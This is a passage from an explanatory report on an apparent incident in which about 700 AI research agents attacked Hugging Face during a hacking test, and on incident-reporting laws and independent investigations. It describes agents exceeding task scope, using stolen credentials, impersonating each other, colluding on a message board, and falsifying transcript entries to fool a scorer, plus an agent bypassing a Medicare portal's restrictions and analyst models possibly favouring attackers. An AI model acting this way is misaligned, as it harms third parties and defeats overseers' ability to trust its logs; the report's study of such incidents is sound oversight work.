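The investigators first ran this test in early August, when OpenAI had given them about 285 transcripts that its staff had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. In a random sample of 100 messages, 15 were about the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace three of those to an author. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and traced 25% of them. Allowing for missed matches, it estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

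OpenAI responded with 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. This time the selection rule was to include every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July, from either model, that mentioned the board's location. The investigators drew another 100 messages from the same dates and got these results.

| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the action that posted the message | 93 |
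| Found the likely author, but the transcript ended before the message | 3 |
| Found the author, but a reset had erased that part of the transcript | 2 |
| Found the likely author, but the action was missing for unknown reasons | 1 |
| Found the likely author of a script that posted the message | 1 |
| Found no author | 1 |

The rows add up to 101. According to the report's text, the investigators partly traced six messages, not seven, so one of the middle rows is probably one too high. This doesn't change the conclusion.

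Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, but that the transcripts recorded only a bit over 90% of it because many had gaps. Some gaps came from resets, which returned an agent's memory and transcript to an earlier state but left its messages on the board. The table includes two messages that a reset had erased from the transcript. Both came from one agent, which later wrote about seeing messages it didn't remember sending.

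With only 100 messages, these estimates are fairly rough. If one message in 100 has no identifiable author, the 95% upper bound on the true share of such messages is about 4.7%, which only just supports a claim that more than 95% have an identifiable author. Finding 93 of the 100 actions is compatible with a true share between 86% and 97%.

The test also covers only what agents posted on the main board, though they used other parts of the package server and exchanged some files through outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages on the server. The investigators found this estimate plausible but did not check it carefully. An agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board could be missing from both records.

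Names on the board were weak evidence of authorship, since any agent could post under any name. On 13 July one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an action nobody wanted. Agents then started signing important messages with cryptographic keys. By the end of that day, 19 agents had posted 429 signed messages, although at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. The investigators needed the transcripts to confirm who had written all the other messages.

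### Transcripts that the agents falsified

At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contain entries that the agents falsified, so these transcripts don't show what the agent really ran or what result it got. The agents wanted to show the imagined scorer a legitimate solution. At least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in altering their transcripts, and an earlier search with looser criteria put the figure at about 50%.

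All the falsified entries that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests. They were easy to recognise because the agents had to prepare each one with actions that remained visible in the transcript, and often explained the purpose in their reasoning. The investigators found no evidence that agents had tried to manipulate this reasoning, though it wasn't necessarily faithful.

The true number is probably higher than 96. For example, the search missed a falsified entry by the agent that started the message board, and a careful forgery would have been harder to find than a crude test. The 3/*n* rule for clean samples does not help here, because it assumes that the examiner recognises every violation in the sample.

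Wijk and colleagues can't rule out undetected tampering, but they doubt that it was extensive. The agents would have had to progress from crude tests to forgeries that left no trace, and the investigators would expect to see some intermediate attempts. Agents also tried to remove earlier entries from their transcripts, apparently without success. This reasoning is persuasive up to 13 July but weaker afterwards, because the agents gained control of more of OpenAI's systems before anyone stopped them.

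OpenAI, however, reports that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors read a different log from the one the investigators received, or if OpenAI looked at different runs. But Wijk and colleagues suspect that a scorer checking for cheating would have read transcripts like theirs. They didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their remit, so the conflict remains unresolved.

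A recorder outside the agents' reach might have exposed the false entries, but a hash chain would not have. For the attack itself, Hugging Face's logs could partly serve that purpose, because they record what arrived at its servers regardless of what the agents' transcripts contain.

### A suspect as the analyst

The investigators could not have read all this material in their six days at OpenAI. If the average transcript was two million tokens long, or about 1.5 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours to read each one and about 65 working years to read the whole set.

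The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that about 5% of the attackers ran on. These agents searched every transcript for 12 kinds of behaviour, rated the results and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. OpenAI provided free computing worth an estimated $400,000, or about $300 per transcript. The investigators read selected passages and checked what they could, but they admit that they often had to rely on the agents' judgement.

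Some of the errors they found were ordinary mistakes. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the falsified entries, so the investigators learned of them only on their third and last visit.

Other errors consistently favoured the attackers. Wijk and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a description that made it look like routine diagnostics. The analyst's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first analyst might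 have exaggerated, because the attacker had approval from the other agents on the message board.

The analysts might also have lied. GPT-5.6 Sol had cooperated with other agents during the attack, and reading about that cooperation might have encouraged it to protect them. The investigators noticed no lies but aren't confident they would have caught any. A model from another company could have provided a partial check, since it would be less likely to protect the agents. The report mentions only OpenAI's models and doesn't state whether others were an option.

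The risk of bias affects some findings more than others. If GPT-5.6 Sol points to a transcript in which an agent breaks into a server, a person can open the transcript and check. To check the finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans, a person would have to read everything the model passed over. Wijk and colleagues, who reported that finding, warn that their searches can't rule out stronger examples.

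### The terms of access

The investigators signed their agreement with OpenAI on 29 July. It limited them to seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added, and to a period OpenAI chose, from 26 June to 13 July. The excluded topics included how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and how well the company had investigated. The investigators could ask for data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. They took no payment apart from the free computing.

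OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. Their private report to the company contained more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed them to quote 30 in the published report, so they paraphrased some of the others. They state at the start of the published report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

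Critics objected to calling an investigation on these terms independent. They said that three people had too little time, that the dates covered left out the 19 July break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and that the questions left out the causes. They also argued that even if OpenAI removed nothing from this report, it could punish an unwelcome one by refusing access after the next incident. Some want the law to make companies accept investigators with powers like the NTSB's.

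The investigators partly concede the last point. They write that they knew they risked discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced how they drafted and redacted the report. But they stand by their conclusions, and they point out that OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data each time. The first invitation was for two days and came with only about 80 transcripts. If the investigation had ended there, it would have missed most of the attack and probably all of the falsified entries.

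I think the arrangement was much better than relying on OpenAI's report alone, but the critics are right about its limits. The statement about redactions covers only what the investigators saw. The findings most embarrassing to OpenAI, such as the falsified transcripts, are easier to trust for the same reason as Uber's damaging log. The reassuring findings deserve more caution, especially those that depend on OpenAI's word, such as the claim that nothing critical is missing from the days before 7 July.

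### Which rules the agents broke

OpenAI doesn't claim that its agents behaved ethically, so the record only had to show that they broke a rule. Each task's instructions, written before the run, told the agent to use only the specified flaw against its target and warned that it would fail if it used another approach. A single authentic entry showing a different approach establishes a breach, even if 10% of the record is missing. The transcripts contain many such entries, and Hugging Face's findings confirm the attack.

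Neither report reproduces the instructions in full, so an outsider can't check whether they explicitly prohibited attacks on other companies. At least some agents interpreted them that way. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but carried on because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same.

Wijk and colleagues conclude that agents often knew their behaviour was unintended. Written statements in which agents acknowledge this are strong evidence against those agents, but the search for them covered only 10 to 30 transcripts, so it doesn't establish how many of the roughly 700 attackers recognised that they were breaking the rules.

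The agents' motives are also only roughly known. GPT-5.6 Sol labelled the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. By its labels, 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in task solutions or other agents' transcripts, while 25 were acting on an assignment from another agent or a division of labour and 21 wanted to help their peers. The investigators didn't have time to check the labels closely.

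A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that had considered alerting a human to the misconduct, and none that did. A few agents showed restraint. One decided not to take part in the attack because it considered it malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, saying this would be social engineering, and the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it. The agent that vetoed the plan had also found the exposed credentials and developed the first successful attack on Hugging Face's servers. An operator who could choose which extracts to publish could therefore make almost any agent look ethical, as this one would if only the transcript of its veto were published.

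At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators of the attack. The investigators think an outside process ended their runs, but they don't know what it was. They also can't say whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

OpenAI's explanation for the behaviour comes from its review of a training run that had contributed to the research model. It found that agents increasingly probed systems outside their task, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it. No outsider has verified this. The outside investigators also did not examine the 27 June decision to let the run continue, because none of their seven questions covered the conduct of OpenAI's staff.

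## Legal duties to log, preserve and report

Wijk and colleagues saw only what OpenAI agreed to show them, because no law required the company to give them access. Laws do require some companies to keep logs and report incidents. The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules, most of which apply only to high-risk systems, such as those that score loan applicants, screen job candidates or serve as safety components in certain products.

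### What the AI Act requires in a log

Under Article 12 of the Act, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help identify situations in which the system may pose a risk or has changed substantially. They must also help the system's provider and deployer monitor it. The provider develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer uses it. If the hospital's delivery robot counted as high-risk, its maker would be the provider and the hospital the deployer.

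Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a police database. These systems have to log when each use began and ended, the database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For other systems, the provider has to work out which events are relevant. The robot's maker could log wheel movements and alarms, leave out the audio behind "consent given", and still argue that it had complied. Article 12 also doesn't require a hash chain or any other protection against the company changing its own logs.

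Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the deployer to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. Six months is enough for a fall that the hospital notices the same day, but some cases need older records. The plaintiffs in the *Benavides* case began asking Tesla for the crash data four years after the crash, and a discrimination complaint may depend on years of decisions. Providers have to keep the technical documentation for ten years, so an investigator who arrives in the third year may find a description of how the system should have worked but no record of what it did.

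Under Article 21, a regulator that gives its reasons can demand the documentation and the logs. An injured patient can't use that power, but under a separate EU directive on product liability, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence once she has made a plausible case. If the maker doesn't disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the maker proves otherwise. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

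### Reporting a serious incident

Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the national regulator. An incident is serious if the system directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU-law duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider has to report as soon as it establishes a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and by these deadlines at the latest:

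| Incident | Days after the provider becomes aware |
|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement (a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several member states) | 2 |
| Death | 10 |
| Any other serious incident | 15 |

The provider can send an incomplete report first and add to it later. The regulator then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

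The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains how to apply these rules. According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, companies could comment until 7 November 2025, and the final version was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission appears not to have adopted a final version, and the draft still contains half-finished lists.

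Under the draft, a system's error causes harm if the harm would not, or probably would not, have happened without the error. Serious harm to health includes a longer stay in hospital. Suppose the robot fails to raise the alarm after a patient falls, and the delay keeps her in hospital for another week. If the hospital works this out on 3 March, it has until 4 March to tell the maker, because deployers must do so "immediately", which under the draft means within 24 hours. If the maker first hears of it on 4 March, it has until 19 March to report. If the maker doesn't answer the hospital within 24 hours, the hospital takes over the maker's duties. But the robot's own log may show no fall, so whether the failure is reported at all could depend on a nurse or a relative asking why nobody came.

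The draft sets a higher threshold for fundamental rights. A provider has to report only infringements that interfere significantly with those rights on a large scale, such as when a credit model excludes people whose names come from a certain region. One unexplained refusal probably wouldn't qualify. A lender that never tests its model, as Massachusetts alleged of Earnest, may never learn of anything to report.

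### Investigating without destroying the evidence

After a serious incident, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. But until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system during its investigation in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The European Commission lists software updates, replaced hardware, changed settings, disabled monitoring tools and modified log files among the alterations to consider.

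The provider therefore has to notify the regulator before it changes the system, but Article 73 doesn't make it wait for a reply or copy the evidence first. This helps a company that may need to repair a dangerous fault within hours, but a regulator that wants to examine the unaltered system has to move quickly. A duty to copy the memory and logs before any repair would preserve more evidence, usually at little cost. It is also unclear whether the notice rule covers a recorder that automatically overwrites its oldest entries, because nobody has decided to alter anything.

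### Systems that the rules leave out

Article 73 doesn't apply to AI in motor vehicles, aircraft or marine equipment, which have their own EU rules. It wouldn't have covered the crashes in Tempe, San Francisco and Key Largo even if they had happened in Europe. Under the AI Act, providers that already have equivalent reporting duties, for example in banking or energy, report only breaches of fundamental rights. If an AI system cut off a city's electricity, the operator would report the blackout under the rules for critical infrastructure. If the system cut off poorer districts first because it used a stand-in for household income, the AI Act would require a report as well. The two-day deadline for infrastructure failures may therefore apply to few systems.

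In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) object that the draft assumes one system and one event. Their example is pricing algorithms at German petrol stations, which reacted to one another and raised prices without explicit coordination. The attack on Hugging Face shows how the draft's causal test could fail. About 700 agents took part, and the attack would probably have succeeded without most of them, so an investigator who applied the test to one agent at a time might find that hardly any had caused the harm. Treating all of OpenAI's agents as a single system would solve the problem in this case, but not where the agents belong to different companies.

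None of these duties on high-risk systems was in practical effect in 2026. According to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*, the Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Article 73 is in a different part of the Act, but it covers only high-risk systems, so no system falls under it until those rules apply.

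### Duties on the makers of the largest models

Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for such models. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets reporting deadlines of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. It also asks companies to keep incident records for at least five years.

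*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the attack on Hugging Face was reportable under the Act, and notes that OpenAI did inform European regulators. It warns that future incidents may not be reportable. One weakness of the Act is that it mainly regulates models on the EU market, while most of the attacking agents ran on a model that OpenAI had never released.

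Two American states have their own rules.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who reports | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Developers of similarly large models, with the heaviest duties on those with revenue above $500 million a year |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
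| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe an incident occurred |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

California defines four types of critical safety incident, and New York's amended Act closely follows its list. The first is harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The second is the theft or misuse of a model's weights, and the third is the loss of control of a model, but both count only if someone is killed or injured. The fourth is a model deceiving its own developer to get round controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows that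 a catastrophe has become materially more likely.

The fourth type might cover the agents that falsified their transcripts in July, because ExploitGym was testing their hacking rather than their honesty, and they were trying to fool a check that they believed OpenAI was running. The developer is the first to judge whether this made a catastrophe materially more likely. *Autonomous hacks show gap in US frontier AI risk response* (Whitford, 2026) identifies the wider problem as serious incidents in testing and training that don't pose an imminent catastrophic risk.

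Neither California's Act nor New York's appears to give the agency that receives a report an express right to the underlying logs. A report in California must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description in plain language and whether the company was using the model internally. California's attorney general could seek the logs in an investigation or a lawsuit, and New York's new office can make further rules. But a company can meet its reporting duty with a few paragraphs, and the agency has little means of checking them. Such accounts can leave out a lot, as Cruise's first crash reports did.

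A federal bill would go further by requiring reports even when nobody has been hurt. Under the proposal by the Republican congressman Nathaniel Moran, developers would have seven days to tell the Department of Commerce about models that try to evade human oversight or resist shutdown, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*.

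### Twelve weeks after the Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching government spending on medicines bypassed restrictions on part of an Australian Medicare statistics portal and opened non-public files. Infosecurity Magazine dates the incident to 18 June. OpenAI learned of it in August, and the magazine reports that Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, heard about it on 10 September, 84 days after it happened.

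Every reporting deadline described so far runs from when a company learns of an incident. A 15-day deadline would have ended on 16 August if OpenAI found out on 1 August, or on 15 September if it found out on 31 August. The table gives the range for each rule.

| Rule | Did it apply? | Start of the clock | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | No. The high-risk rules had not begun, and a general research agent probably isn't high-risk | August | 16 August to 15 September |
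| AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | Doubtful. The harm was outside the EU and may not have been serious enough | August | 6 August to 5 September, if it was a serious cybersecurity breach |
| SB 53 | Probably not. Nobody was hurt, and the agent got round the portal's controls, not OpenAI's | August | 16 August to 15 September |
| RAISE Act | No. It was not yet in force | August | 4 August to 3 September |
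| Australia's Privacy Act | Only to Services Australia, and only if the files contained personal information whose exposure could cause serious harm | 10 September | 30 days to assess the breach, ending on 10 October |

So these laws probably didn't require OpenAI to tell anyone. Even if they had all applied, OpenAI would have had to tell officials in Brussels, Sacramento or New York, not the agency whose files the agent had opened. The notice of 10 September would have missed a three-day or five-day deadline on any possible date of discovery, and would have met a 15-day deadline only if OpenAI had found out on or after 26 August.

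Better monitoring would have saved more time than a stricter reporting deadline. Between 44 and 74 of the 84 days passed before OpenAI knew what its agent had done, and no deadline was running during that time. Deadlines that start only when a company learns of an incident even give a slight advantage to companies that don't look for incidents. In the test where an agent created false identities, by contrast, AISI's monitoring detected unusual traffic leaving the system, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that staff contained the incident within an hour.

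A six-month retention rule would have preserved the agent's log until 18 December, long enough for an investigation that started in September. But a log and a prompt notice would not have been enough to establish whether the agent broke its rules. Investigators would also have needed to know what its instructions permitted, what the portal displayed when it refused access, and whether the agent recognised that refusal as a prohibition or treated it as a technical fault. The laws require companies to keep a record and send a notice, and Article 73 adds an inquiry into causes, but none of them requires anyone to decide whether the system behaved ethically. The European Commission's *AI Act* page says that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a particular decision.

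### Proposals for independent inquiries

On 28 July 2026, eight days after OpenAI connected its agents to Hugging Face, METR published a proposal for investigating such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, companies would track every incident in which an agent clearly acts against its developers' or users' intentions. Independent researchers would lead, or at least review, deeper investigations of the worst incidents.

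METR wants these investigations to establish which models took part, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. Investigators would then look for the cause in training, for instance by checking whether it had rewarded similar behaviour, and assess whether the company's planned fix addresses that cause.

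For this, outsiders would need complete transcripts, interviews with staff, permission to run the models themselves and tools for searching the training data. Ideally, the company would also train versions of the model without certain data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR's staff got much less access at OpenAI a few weeks later. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests that a narrower one could establish the basic facts first. METR has a stake in the idea because it is one of the few organisations that do this work and has raised money partly for it.

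Under a voluntary scheme, a company can refuse to cooperate. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation as OpenAI had. The article calls for a regulator that can compel companies to hand over evidence.

Two bills in Congress would create an investigating board. Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act on 18 November 2026. It would set up a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the board would examine major cyber incidents affecting American organisations, identify their root causes and recommend improvements. It would have no power to regulate or enforce, and its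 reviews would not assign civil or criminal liability. According to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, the board would publish its criteria for selecting cases and need a majority vote to open one.

The bill includes rules on the board's access to information, but neither account mentions a power to subpoena evidence. A rival bill from Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, includes one. ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* describes an independent five-member board that would have to publish its findings and would run a voluntary, anonymous system for reporting near misses. The subpoena power would make a large difference in a case like Hugging Face, where OpenAI set the terms of access. Neither board would likely investigate the Medicare portal, because it belongs to a foreign government.

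Both bills will lapse if the current Congress doesn't pass them before it ends in early January 2027. Democrats won both chambers in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) mentions a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking another bill, the FRONTIER Act, to expand safety incident reporting.

### Candour, secrets and cost

The argument for excluding liability findings is that witnesses will speak more candidly, as in air crash investigations. At OpenAI, the most useful witnesses would be the staff who advised on 27 June that the run need not stop, and they have the most to lose by explaining why. But even if a board assigns no blame, prosecutors or plaintiffs may be able to use what it collects. NTSB reports can't be used in civil lawsuits. If Congress wants the same candour about AI, it should protect what witnesses tell the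 board and leave the original logs available to courts. The logs existed before anyone promised confidentiality, so using them in court wouldn't discourage witnesses from talking.

The law on self-incrimination also gives an investigator a stronger claim to a log than to an explanation of it. In the United States, an engineer may refuse to testify, but the constitutional right to silence doesn't cover companies, so the company must still hand over its records in response to a valid subpoena. Under EU competition case law, the Commission can't force a company to admit a violation but can demand existing documents. Reporting duties put companies in a more awkward position, because an honest report may expose them to a lawsuit and a dishonest one is an offence in itself. Cruise, for example, paid its criminal fine for submitting a false report about the crash.

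Trade secrets are a good reason to limit what the public sees, but a weaker reason to refuse an investigator access. An agent's transcript can reveal security flaws, customers' data and details of how a company trains its models. California exempts incident reports from its public records law for these reasons, and the AI Act requires regulators to keep information confidential. But this secrecy means outsiders can't check whether a company reported at all, or whether the agency did anything. Publishing the number and type of reports would partly address this, and California is due to start publishing anonymised summaries in 2027. A company could also deposit a hash of its logs with an outside party on the day of the incident.

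Storing a log is cheap, and a short notice takes a lawyer and an engineer a few hours, but an investigation is expensive. The outside investigators at OpenAI used computing worth an estimated $400,000 without examining causes. METR's risk report of May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which agents at major developers had acted against their users' intentions. At $400,000 each, the computing alone for investigating all 44 would cost $17.6 million. The largest developers could afford that, but there may not be enough qualified investigators, and a small robot maker could not pay for even one such inquiry.

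It therefore makes sense to require logs from everyone, notices for serious incidents and full investigations only for the worst. But this requires somebody to rank an incident before anyone has investigated it, as OpenAI's on-call staff did on 27 June.
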